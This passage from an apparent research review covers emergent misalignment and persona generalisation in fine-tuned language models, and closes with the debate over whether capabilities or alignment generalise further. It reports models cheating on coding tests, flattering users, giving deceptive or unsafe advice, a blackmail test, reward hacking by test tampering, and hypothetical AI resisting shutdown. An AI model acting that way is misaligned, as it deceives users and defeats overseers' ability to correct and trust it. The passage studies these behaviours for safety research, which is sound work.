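If spread depends on so many details, being able to predict it would help. For *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, researchers trained five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to flatter users who asked about law or medicine. They varied several settings, including the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), which spanned six orders of magnitude. The resulting models ranged from almost unchanged to almost always unsafe.

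For each pair of domains, the results from all five models lie close to a single line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where p_in and p_out are the rates of the behaviour in the training domain and the other domain. The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, and 98% becomes 2.

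Researchers measured a slope β of 0.63 for models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself (DIY) repairs. Suppose, for illustration, that α is −0.5. If a model gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, the right-hand side is −0.5 + 0.63 × 1 = 0.13, which corresponds to unsafe answers to 55% of DIY questions. A medical rate of 98% gives a DIY rate of 78%, and a medical rate of 50% gives 31%.

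The lines fit the pooled data closely but predict new models less exactly. Lines fitted to four models predicted the fifth with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both unsafe advice and flattery. For some models, the shared line is a poor fit. When models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

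The standard for unsafe advice was also much looser than the one in Betley's experiments. The researchers' judge rated 25.4% of the answers about medicine and DIY as unsafe, while only 4.3% of the same answers met Betley's criteria for misalignment. Most of what spreads is therefore carelessness in another kind of advice, not a wish to harm people. The relationship remained roughly linear under Betley's criteria.

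### Why regularisation leaves the slope alone

Developers usually rely on regularisation to stop a model from over-learning its training data. It limits how far or in what ways the weights can change. One method, weight decay, shrinks the weights towards zero, and another trains only a small LoRA correction. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* reports that neither method changed the slope much. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, slopes differed by at most 0.13 between amounts of weight decay, and by at most 0.13 between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Stronger limits could reduce unsafe DIY advice, but mainly because the model also learned less of the unsafe medical advice.

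A simple model that the researchers don't themselves propose shows how this could happen. Suppose that training pushes a model towards unsafe advice with strength t, and that each question produces an unsafe answer once t exceeds that question's resistance. If resistance follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s in each domain, the rate of unsafe answers in a domain is Φ((t − m)/s). Combining the equations for the two domains to eliminate t gives

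Φ⁻¹(p_out) = (m_in − m_out)/s_out + (s_in/s_out) Φ⁻¹(p_in).

This is the observed straight line. Its slope depends on how much resistance varies in each domain, not on t. Weight decay, the learning rate and the length of training would all change the strength of the push, so they would move a model along the line without changing the line. A slope below one would mean that resistance varies more outside the training domain than inside it.

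The slope did depend on which layers the researchers trained. They trained three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. For medical training and DIY testing, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. With α at −0.5 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe answers to 98% of medical questions would do so for 78% of DIY questions after early-layer training and 59% after late-layer training. Training late layers gave the lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons across models and domains.

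Intercepts can differ as well as slopes, so the researchers also compared pairs of models with nearly equal in-domain rates. Across all pairs, training late layers instead of early ones lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 points, but the median reduction was 28 points among pairs where both models gave unsafe answers to at least half of the in-domain questions. Late-layer training is therefore most useful when a developer wants a model to learn a behaviour thoroughly and keep it in one domain.

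Nobody has yet explained the effect of layer depth. Steering the Qwen model along a direction for unsafe advice had the strongest effect in the middle layers, but the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. These results don't match what one might expect if early layers held the general representation of recklessness and late layers handled details of the answer. They also suggest that the layers where steering best brings out a disposition are not necessarily those where training makes it spread.

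The depth effect also applies to skills. When the researchers trained only late layers of the same Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, improvements carried over less to other kinds of text and other languages. Changes in late layers may depend more on the particular inputs the model saw in training.

Flattery behaved differently from unsafe advice. It appeared about as often outside the training domain as inside it, and it made little difference whether early or late layers had learned. The researchers suggest that flattery spreads so easily that other domains act like part of the training domain. The form of the questions may explain why. In their examples, a user states a mistaken belief about law or medicine, and the model enthusiastically agrees. The model can agree with a mistaken belief about money in the same way, so it only needs to recognise the form of the message.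 To give unsafe advice, by contrast, it has to find something dangerous to recommend in each new subject.

### Training under one prompt and testing under another

A behaviour can also spread between contexts within a single subject. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI, which had rewarded a chatbot for metaphors about creatures under a prompt for a nerdy persona. The metaphors spread to other personas, and the chatbot mentioned goblins in conversations where they made no sense.

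The persona hierarchy model explains such cases by proposing that a shared default persona influences a language model's behaviour under every prompt. If the training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, training changes the default persona too, and the behaviour spreads to other prompts. If it brings out a very different persona, the change is limited to that prompt.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering users, and cheating on coding tests. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message), which gave 120 fine-tuned models. The narrowness of a behaviour was

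narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

Before any fine-tuning, they had also measured how far each prompt was from the default persona. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model with and without the prompt, averaged the last-token activations for each condition, and calculated one minus the cosine similarity of the two averages. Distance correlated positively with narrowness, with an average correlation across the four behaviours of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly half the variation in narrowness for Qwen and a third for Llama.

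The researchers also changed the distance, to test whether closeness to the default persona causes the spread or only correlates with it. They trained Qwen to respond to web texts under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt, which reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then taught the model to cheat under the playful prompt. Its narrowness was about zero, compared with 18.5 points for a model that had skipped the first step. The same comparison showed a drop from 26.0 to 5.6 for flattery, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

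A less interesting explanation for this result is that a model trained to respond the same way with and without the playful prompt may have learned to ignore the prompt. Anything it then learns under the prompt will also appear without it, even if there is no shared persona. Training the model to respond under the playful prompt as it would under three other character prompts also made later behaviour less narrow, though generally by less. The prompt's distance from the default didn't always predict how widely the behaviour spread. Matching a "competitor" character left the prompt further from the default than matching an "amnesiac" one did, yet goblins then spread more widely.

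A method for confining behaviours gives better evidence for a shared default. While training a model under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the researchers penalised any change in its responses when there was no system prompt. Soligo's team used a similar penalty to confine bad advice to medicine. With this penalty, Qwen's goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. The researchers never applied the penalty to those other prompts, so preserving the default behaviour evidently limited the spread to them as well.

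After ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems, Qwen cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the prompt, even when the prompt forbade it. Adding the penalty almost eliminated cheating, even under the training prompt, and kept most of the improvement in accuracy. The persona hierarchy model instead predicts that cheating should persist under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try cheating, so reinforcement learning had few successful attempts to reward.

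They also tested which tokens carried the behaviour by replacing activations with those from before training. Replacing them on the system prompt weakened narrow behaviours most, while replacing them on the tokens that open the assistant's turn had more effect on broad behaviours. The effect on broad behaviours fits the piggyback hypothesis, since every conversation contains those opening tokens, but it also fits the idea that the model represents a default persona at those tokens.

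### Which values move together

A change that spreads may reach some dispositions and not others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured this for 66 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution. They trained four base models separately on each of 49 of these values, using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. In the second method, a model learns from pairs of answers to prefer the one that better expresses the value.

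Liu and colleagues tested every trained model on more than 11,000 scenarios in which two values support different actions. Like Domingues's team, they measured an increase in a score as a share of how far it could still rise. They measured a decrease as a share of the starting score, so if training a model to be considerate lowers its honesty score from 0.60 to 0.45, the change is −0.25. Decreases matter because training a model toward one good value can weaken another. They cite work in which making models more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

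The researchers then tried to predict these changes from how similar two values were. Similarity between written descriptions of the values predicted almost nothing (rank correlation 0.05). Similarity between the activations the values produced, measured with persona vectors or related methods, reached 0.45. No measure that treats the two values symmetrically could have exceeded about 0.89, because training on one value can affect a second value more than training on the second affects the first.

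A correlation of 0.45 is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The gap between the two methods shows that developers can't rely on the meanings of words to predict side effects, since two values that sound unrelated may still lead a model to act in similar ways. The pattern of similarities was much the same in all the models (average correlation 0.84), so a map of values made from one model may be useful for another.

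Similarity between persona vectors also helped predict how firmly a model holds its values. The researchers trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted an answer that violated those values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models whose six values had more similar persona vectors recovered more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not significantly predict recovery.

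### Why some questions change more than others

A disposition can spread much more to some questions than to others, and averaging over many questions hides this. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on insecure code and several kinds of bad advice. In one comparison, average harmlessness scores ranged from 73 on some questions to 99 on others, so the models had hardly changed on the highest-scoring questions.

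The researchers could partly predict the scores before fine-tuning. They recorded the original model's activations for each question, without any answer, and fitted a simple statistical model that related them to the scores after fine-tuning. It explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fitting. Activations from the pretrained base model worked about as well. Scores after fine-tuning also correlated weakly, at about 0.3, with the base model's own scores on the same questions. One would expect this if narrow training partly returns a model to behavior learned in pretraining, as Kutasov and colleagues think happened in the blackmail scenario.

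Zhang and colleagues found that the same question got different scores depending on the training data, so how the original model represents a question can't be the only influence on its score. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test questions in similar ways, and that the shifts were more alike for questions whose activations had been closer together before fine-tuning.

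Misalignment also generally rose as the training loss fell and the model fit its data more closely. The researchers tried several learning-rate schedules, looking for one that would teach the model bad financial advice equally well but make it generalize that advice less. None was meaningfully better, which agrees with the finding that ordinary training settings only move a model along the probit line.

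One of their datasets complicates the link between bad answers and broad misalignment. They collected chemistry questions from a public forum, each with its most and least popular answers. Training on the unpopular answers caused more misalignment, but training on the popular ones also caused some. In Wang's experiments, by contrast, no set of correct answers had this effect. Forum users write more bluntly than an assistant does and give fewer warnings, so training on even their good answers may weaken habits from safety training.

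### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Behaviour tends to spread between situations that a model represents in similar ways before training. Zhao and colleagues found this for prompts, Liu and colleagues for values, and Zhang and colleagues for individual questions. How similar two situations look to a human reader is a poor guide to whether behaviour will spread between them. For example, the ethical advice that changed Claude's behaviour looked much less like the blackmail test than the test-like scenarios did.

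The persona hierarchy model could explain that case. In the test-like scenarios, a system prompt gave the AI a strong goal, which may have taken it far from the default persona. A user asking for advice is having an ordinary conversation with the default assistant, so training on advice should spread further. But by the same reasoning, Claude 4's original safety training should have spread too, since it also consisted of ordinary conversations, and it did not prevent blackmail. Zhao's experiments covered only fixed system prompts, so they don't show whether the idea applies when the context develops through emails and tool use.

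The results on regularisation also conflict. Drake and Eberstadt found that LoRA training on insecure code produced about ten times as many misaligned answers as full fine-tuning, but *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* reports nearly the same slope for both methods on medical advice. A slope describes how two rates are related, not how high they are, so both findings could be true if one method taught the insecure code more thoroughly than the other. Training on insecure code might also have different effects from training on advice, as it does in several other experiments.

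Bad conduct often spreads from examples alone, while good conduct seems to need reasons, and this difference is the hardest to explain. The insecure code in Betley's experiment came with no explanation of why anyone would write it. But reasons can't be strictly necessary for good conduct to spread, since OpenAI's reinforcement learning spread beneficial traits widely by rewarding better answers. In both cases, the model was trained to do something it did not already do. Insecure code is a sharp departure for a helpful assistant, and the OpenAI conversations were difficult enough for answers to vary in quality. By contrast, an assistant trained to decline to blackmail someone is usually being trained to do what it would have done anyway.

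## Comparing dispositions and skills on equal terms

Misalignment rates are usually near zero before fine-tuning, so a rise of a few percentage points stands out. When accuracy on a skill starts at a middling level, a gain of the same size can look like a failure to transfer. Some of the contrast between dispositions and skills may therefore come from how researchers measure them.

### A transfer ratio

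One way to put the two on the same footing is to divide the change outside the training domain by the change inside it:

T = Δ_out / Δ_in,

with both changes in percentage points. A ratio of 1 means that the change is as large elsewhere as in the training domain, and 0 means that it stays where it was trained. A negative ratio means that scores moved in opposite directions. The Transferability Index that Huan and colleagues use is a version of this ratio based on relative gains.

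For Betley's insecure-code model, the change outside the training domain is about 20 points on the eight selected questions and 5.9 points on the 48 others. The change inside the domain is the rise in how often the model writes insecure code. That rise can't exceed 100 points, so the ratio of outside change to inside change is at least about 0.20 for the selected questions and 0.06 for the others. If the rise were 80 points, the ratios would be about 0.25 and 0.07.

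The skill figures come from the 18 published models that Hu and colleagues compared. One of them, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. It gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere, one third as much.

| Training | Change in-domain | Change out-of-domain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, eight selected questions | at most 100 | 20 | at least 0.20 |
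| Insecure code, 48 other questions | at most 100 | 5.9 | at least 0.06 |
| DeepScaleR, mathematics | 5.1 | 1.7 | 0.33 |
| Average of 18 published models | 2.87 | −3.19 | −1.11 |

By this measure, the best-known example of a spreading disposition spread less than a modest gain in mathematics, unless the rise in insecure code was under about 60 points. The average for skills is much worse, but the ratios vary widely. Ten of the 18 models improved in their training domain, and their ratios range from −3.8 to 1.9, with a median of about −0.2. Three of the ten are above 0.8.

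### Why the ratios are only roughly comparable

For DeepScaleR, both changes are in accuracy. For the insecure-code model, one change is in the security of its code and the other is in malice, a different behaviour. A closer parallel would be whether the model also became careless in other work, such as drafting contracts. Where researchers have counted the same behaviour inside and outside the training domain, dispositions transfer better. Flattery, for example, appeared about as often outside as inside, which implies a ratio near 1 if the model rarely flattered anyone before training.

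The ratio also becomes meaningless when a model learns little. Excluding the two Absolute Zero models that gained most, the 16 remaining models in Hu's comparison lost an average of 0.22 points in-domain and 3.66 elsewhere. Dividing the loss elsewhere by the in-domain loss gives a ratio of about +17, although both averages fell. Huan's index has the same weakness. On tasks that need little reasoning, the supervised copy that had learned less mathematics scored higher than the other supervised copy (29.0% against 21.1%) but had a much worse index (−250.2 against −41.2).

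Percentage points are a debatable unit too. A rise from 0.1% to 5% multiplies a behaviour by fifty, while a rise from 50% to 55% changes it little, although both are about five points. The odds, p/(1 − p), capture this difference. Hu and colleagues report that training multiplied DeepScaleR's odds of a correct answer by 1.36 in mathematics and 1.07 elsewhere. Taking logarithms, its transfer ratio becomes

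ln 1.07 / ln 1.36 ≈ 0.22.

If insecure code and malicious answers both started at 0.1%, and insecure code rose to 80%, the insecure-code model's ratio on the same scale would be 0.67 for the eight questions and 0.50 for the 48. If both started at 1%, the ratios would be 0.54 and 0.31. The change of scale makes the disposition's ratio higher than the skill's again.

Percentage points show how often a user will meet the behaviour, and log-odds better show how far training has moved the model, so neither scale is the single correct one. The straight lines that relate unsafe advice in two domains use the probit, a scale much like log-odds. Averages can mislead on any scale. The mean odds ratio of Hu's 18 models outside their training domains is 1.32, which looks like an improvement, but one model with a ratio of 8.50 produces that result. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to extreme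 values, is 0.92.

The starting point also matters because a behaviour that starts at zero can't become rarer, so training that makes some models worse and others better would show up only as harm. Accuracy can move in both directions, and gains in some models cancel losses in others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a related pattern, in which the models that were best aligned at the start deteriorated most after training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60, regardless of size). Part of this pattern arises because better-aligned models have more room to get worse.

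The ratio can also vary for a single disposition. In the inoculation experiments by Tan and colleagues, adding one sentence to the training prompts sharply reduced broad misalignment, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour. The same training answers can therefore give a high ratio or one close to zero, depending on the prompts.

### What a misalignment rate counts

In most studies, a judge model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment and one for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the result depends on these choices by scoring identical answers in different ways.

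For one model, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the cut-off counted. For another, trained on legal data, counting those scores was enough to raise the rate from 26.87% to 42.00%, because about 15% of its answers scored exactly 30, the cut-off. Judges evidently tend to give round scores. Averaging over all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, produced 32.71% under either rule. But this doesn't remove differences between judges, so rates from studies with different judges are not comparable.

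The judge's instructions may also bias its scores. The usual prompt includes a warning that the model might be harmful to humans and an instruction not to miss any harmful cases.

Gupta's team then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless datasets. One had 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes in art and music, and the other had 200 correct answers that mentioned manure, stool samples and the like. The models gave misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time, respectively. A different study reports 4.0% for training on insecure code. So in a model this small, insecure code may cause no more misalignment than odd but harmless data. Not all fine-tuning has this effect, though. When Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on popular tastes instead of unpopular ones, no misalignment appeared.

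Misalignment rates also depend on how a study handles incoherent answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* explains that a judge tends to score gibberish as misaligned because gibberish doesn't decline to endorse harm. Without a minimum level of coherence, the misalignment rate would rise whenever a model became less fluent. Even with a minimum, studies divide by different totals. Gupta's 5.9% is 54 out of 918 coherent answers, but 54 out of all 1,200 answers would be 4.5%.

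Some questions meant to be general fall within a model's training domain. One of Betley's eight questions asks how to make a quick buck, so a model trained on risky financial advice can answer it badly without having generalised. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore counts an answer only if a classifier also places it outside the training domain. Style can also mislead a judge. A model fine-tuned on fiction may answer a serious question about scuba diving with a story, and the judge may mark the answer as misaligned.

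These problems matter most for small rates. They make it risky to compare 4% in one paper with 6% in another, or to treat either as evidence of an evil persona. They cast much less doubt on a rise from almost nothing to 20% or 40%, especially when a control model stays near zero under the same judge.

### Eight behaviours with matched controls

Domingues and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Gupta's paper, designed their benchmark of eight behaviours to address these criticisms. It leaves out questions from the training domain and averages the results of two judges from different companies. It also tests each model's science knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions, so that lost competence isn't mistaken for misconduct.

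The controls are the strongest part of the design. On the benchmark's scale, where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible outcome, models trained on bad data scored 0.233 on average. Models trained on good answers, nearly always to the same prompts, scored −0.023. The difference was largest for deception, which rose by 0.429 after bad data and fell by 0.114 after good data. Unexpectedly, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.275 after training on secure code, whereas no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code was the only control that used different prompts from its harmful counterpart.

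The choice of cut-off mattered less in Domingues and colleagues' tests than in Gupta's. They tried 15 combinations of cut-offs, and the ranking of the eight models changed at most by a swap between close neighbours. The size of the effect typically varied by 3% to 12%, except for the model that had hardly changed. Lost competence explains little of the effect, since its correlation with the behavioural changes was never stronger than −0.27.

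The judges agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, but less well with a human annotator. Their agreement with the annotator averaged only about 0.6, and for deception it was 0.44 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Deception is also the behaviour that changed most, so the largest effect in the benchmark is based on some of its least reliable scores.

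Still, the benchmark results bear directly on the worry about starting points. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.3-70B expressed hostility to humans 0% of the time and gave deceptive answers 46% of the time. Across the thirteen harmful datasets, the first rate rose by an average of 35 percentage points and the second by 24. So a disposition can change a great deal outside the training domain even if it starts from a middling rate, as most skills do.

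Two of the datasets allow a better estimate of the transfer ratio for dispositions. One trains a model to invent facts and the other to flatter, each across many subjects. Domingues and colleagues measured the trained behaviour on the few subjects missing from the data. Averaged over the eight models, it rose by 0.61 for invented facts and 0.38 for flattery. The behaviours that training had not targeted rose by 0.31 and 0.33 respectively. Dividing the untargeted rise by the trained one gives ratios of about 0.5 for invented facts and 0.9 for flattery. These ratios are rough, because only 23 questions about invented facts and 71 about flattery remained after the researchers removed the training subjects, but they suggest that much of the change spreads to other kinds of misconduct.

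The benchmark also measures damage to skills, which may be a fairer counterpart to emergent misalignment than improvement is. Training on a dataset of wrong answers to mathematics problems lowered accuracy in school mathematics by an average of 22.6 points across the models. Science knowledge fell by 0.3 points and instruction following rose by 0.7, so the transfer ratio for the damage is practically zero. Yet the same models' deception score rose by 0.31.

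This is close to the original contrast, with the data, models and training method held constant. But the models may still have been able to do the mathematics and merely learned to answer it wrongly. In that case, the 22.6 points would partly measure a disposition that stayed in its domain. Damage to skills can also spread to other domains, as when training on wrong legal advice lowered scores by 10.6 points in science and 5.6 in mathematics.

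Domingues and colleagues also checked how far the eight behaviours move together. They calculated an effective number of independent dimensions from the eigenvalues λ of the correlations between behaviours:

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

If all eight behaviours varied together perfectly, d would be 1, and if they were unrelated it would be 8. The result was 1.63, compared with 7.38 for shuffled data. A single component accounted for 77.5% of the variation, whereas OpenAI found a corresponding share of only 28.2% among its released models. However, the researchers had first removed the differences between datasets, so most of the remaining variation was between models. Ministral-3-14B changed a lot on almost all the behaviours and Qwen3.8-27B on none, which alone would create a strong common component. That component may reflect how strongly each model responds to fine-tuning more than any single character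 trait.

### Learning divisors and flattery together

Adding a few competence tests to a benchmark can show that a skill survived, but not how far a newly trained skill spreads. In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a skill and a disposition with the same examples. They fine-tuned Gemma, a Google model with about two billion parameters, on problems about the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. In some examples, the user asks for the answer, and in others, the user proposes one and asks the assistant to confirm it. The proposed answer is always right, so the assistant always agrees without saying anything false.

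The model got better at these problems and at finding remainders, a step in the calculation that doesn't appear in the data. It also started to confirm users' wrong answers about greatest common divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medicine. The researchers counted a wrong confirmation as flattery only if the model answered correctly when asked the question on its own, so ignorance can't explain the increase.

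The flattery spread to subjects far from the training data, though it was stronger in other areas of mathematics than in medicine or geography. The confidence intervals were wide. The comparison also favored flattery over skills, because a model can agree with a user on any subject, but practice with divisors can't teach it the capital of Australia. Computing remainders is the only new skill in the experiment that the training could plausibly have improved.

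The flattery had spread from divisors to capital cities, but training against it did not generalize in the other direction. Azarbal and colleagues added examples in which the assistant rejects false claims about capital cities, and the model still confirmed wrong answers about divisors. Only examples about divisors stopped it from doing so.

In their simplest experiment, they taught Gemma an arbitrary rule for assigning colours to points, each accompanied by a word from one of seven categories. Once the model followed the rule perfectly, they swapped two of the colours, but only for words about positive emotions. The model learned the swap, and its accuracy in every other category fell to zero. Guessing would have scored higher, so the model was probably applying the swap everywhere. Narrow training can evidently have broad effects even on a rule that is neither moral nor social, as long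 as one simple change fits all the new examples.

### Other experiments that measure both

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, from early 2026, shows that fine-tuning can affect misconduct and competence separately. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B either on answers written in an evil character or on Wang's dataset of incorrect advice. The evil answers made the models strongly misaligned but barely changed their scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The incorrect advice lowered MMLU scores across subjects but caused almost no misalignment.

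The first result makes it hard to explain misalignment as a side effect of lost ability. But the evil answers are openly malicious, so the models had less to generalise than they would from insecure code. The second result conflicts with Wang's finding that incorrect advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The two teams used similarly strict definitions of misalignment, so the difference may come from the later work's smaller models.

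Another approach is to check whether a model that learned a skill together with one habit can still use that skill with a different habit. Researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on two tasks at once, each with its own answer style, and then asked for the opposite style. The pairs of styles were bold or plain text, hedged or confident answers, and step-by-step reasoning or direct answers.

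On easy tasks, such as looking up symbols in a table or answering questions about recent events, the model did nearly as well after a switch between bold and plain text or between hedging and confidence. On chess puzzles, the same switches reduced its accuracy substantially, and the loss grew late in training. The model also had trouble answering questions about recent events directly if it had learned to answer them with step-by-step reasoning, the style most closely tied to ability. Harder skills may depend more on the style in which a model learned them. But the evidence is weak, because chess differs from the other tasks in more than difficulty and the model increasingly failed to change style when asked.

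Very small models may not learn the disposition at all. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) describes attempts to teach habits such as self-correction to models from three families, in coding and French cooking. The models picked up the openings, the hedging phrases and the wording of self-correction. But a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered from only 7.5% of its errors, down from 10.5%, and its accuracy at writing short programs fell from 36% to 28%. A judge that read only the wording could easily have concluded that the disposition had changed.

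Skills, like dispositions, can pass from a teacher model to a student by subliminal learning. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), the teacher had learned to code, and the student trained only on the teacher's single-token answers to prompts unrelated to code. The student then solved 51.2% of a set of programming problems, compared with 45.9% for a control trained on the same answers in shuffled order. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 1.2 to 9.6 points. The student improved only in the skill its teacher had learned, so this isn't transfer from one skill to another, but it shows that training data can improve a skill without resembling it.

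### The experiment still missing

All of these experiments leave the distinction between dispositions and skills confounded with the distinction between selection and acquisition. Either could explain why malice spreads but competence in law doesn't. A decisive experiment would vary the two independently while training copies of the same model in a single domain.

| | Already available to the model | New to the model |
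|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Giving reckless advice | Following an invented code of conduct that resembles nothing in human writing |
| Skill | Giving correct answers again after earlier training to answer badly in every domain | Calculating with an invented system of units |

The new skill would have to be useful in every domain of the test. Invented units could appear in questions about drug doses, loans or engine parts. A newly learned theorem would not come up in such questions, so its failure to help in medicine would not be evidence of poor transfer. Researchers would need to bring all four behaviours to the same starting rate, say 30%, and stop each run when the rate in the training domain reached 70%. They could then measure them in the same unfamiliar domains, with questions in the same format, and repeat every run several times. Controls trained on the same prompts with ordinary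 answers would show how much of the change came from fine-tuning in general.

If both dispositions spread and both skills stayed in their domain, the experiment would strongly support the view that models represent character and competence differently. If reckless advice and the restored answers spread but the invented code and the invented units did not, the important difference would be between selection and acquisition. The restored answers would be the most informative case, because if a few hundred correct answers in mathematics also brought back a model's hidden competence in law, a skill would have spread the way a persona does.

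## The dispute over whether capabilities or alignment generalise further

Nate Soares (2022) argued in *A Central AI Alignment Problem* that the capabilities of AI systems generalise further than their alignment, which seems to contradict the later finding that dispositions spread more widely than skills. In this debate, capabilities are all of a system's skills, including planning, and a system is aligned if it has the dispositions its developers want. Others have since argued the opposite of Soares's view. The two sides often mean different things by "generalise", and fine-tuning experiments are relevant to only some of those meanings.

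### The case that capabilities go further

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects that an AI system will eventually perform well in fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering, without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the good conduct its developers trained into it will not carry over to those fields.

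His main reason is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and make plans that work, so training on each of them pushes a system towards general competence. But a competent system can pursue almost any goal, and nothing pushes it as strongly towards the goal its developers want.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky attributes the difference to feedback. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, and training corrects whatever produced them. For example, a model that is wrong about what a programming function does will write programs that fail. But suppose a model has learned to seek approval when its developers wanted honesty. If both goals lead to the same answers in training, there is no error to correct, and the model may act on the wrong goal later.

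Better planning may also undermine trained restraint, because a system can usually pursue its goal more effectively if nobody shuts it down. In a hypothetical example from Soares, a company trains an AI to accept being removed from video games and to answer moral questions correctly, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn in this example, the training that corrected the AI's wishful thinking still works, but the training to accept shutdown does not.

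Both writers rely on human evolution as their one real example. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, which gave humans appetites for things like food and sex. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they did not make it their overriding goal, and they even invented contraception. Their skills, however, generalised far enough to take them to the Moon.

The analogy with evolution is open to dispute. One commenter on *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* (2022), a list of arguments on both sides, points out that people still pursue food, status and children, the things evolution could shape them to want. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a goal, whereas pretrained language models can represent good and bad characters before anyone tries to align them.

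The claim that nothing corrects values is also too strong. *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* notes that developers also train models on human preferences, so bad conduct does get corrected. One reply in the discussion is that this training corrects whatever its scoring penalises, which may not be what people want. Reward hacking supports this reply, because a model that successfully tampers with its tests gets rewarded for it.

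### The case that alignment goes further

A paper on training with human feedback mentions in passing a suspicion that a reward model, which scores answers, usually generalises better than the model that writes them. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge took this as a sign that values are easier to learn than the ability to act on them, and gave five reasons.

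Developers can often make a working reward model by adding a small network, or even a single layer, to a much larger language model, so judging outcomes seems to take little beyond what the large model has already learned. Millidge expects recognising a good outcome to be easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Adults, in his view, rarely mistake bad situations for good ones but often fail to get what they want. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. Uncertainty is also less of a problem for values than for capabilities, because a system can treat an outcome of uncertain value as bad, but has to explore to learn how to achieve something.

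*Will Capabilities Generalise More?* contains a related argument, that alignment requires only a pointer to knowledge a model already has. Training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, whereas fine-tuning it to summarise cost thousands. The model acquired its knowledge in the initial training, and fine-tuning selected from it, which fits the experiments in which a small amount of data changed a model's persona.

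But most of Millidge's reasons concern the ability to judge, which is itself a skill. A model can recognise the right action and not take it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of ChatGPT, which says that psychotic people's delusions should not be encouraged and then encourages them. Millidge's comparison with proofs has a similar gap, since a system that can easily check an answer may still not act on the result. Millidge accepts that a model trained directly against a reward model may find the reward model's flaws, and says he doesn't fully understand how training instils values.

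### Byrnes and autonomous learning

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tried to reconcile the two positions by asking how autonomously a system learns. In his example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, because they would produce ideas, keep the ones that made sense and build on those. An AI that could do the same in any field would keep finding options that its developers had never considered.

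When Byrnes wrote, he thought released models could not do this to any significant degree. Formal mathematics was a partial exception, because a proof checker can determine which ideas to keep. Law, military strategy and moral philosophy have no such checker, so a system would have to rely on its own judgement.

Millidge's argument is persuasive as long as an AI doesn't learn in this open-ended way. Byrnes opposes making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one, and an AI that had learned human preferences could likewise apply them to things nobody can do yet. But once an AI does learn in this way, its discoveries change the situations in which its motives have to work. Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary designer who built humans to pass on their genes and returned 100,000 years later. Human brains would be much the same, but the designer would probably be surprised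 to find people using birth control and exploring video games instead of their surroundings.

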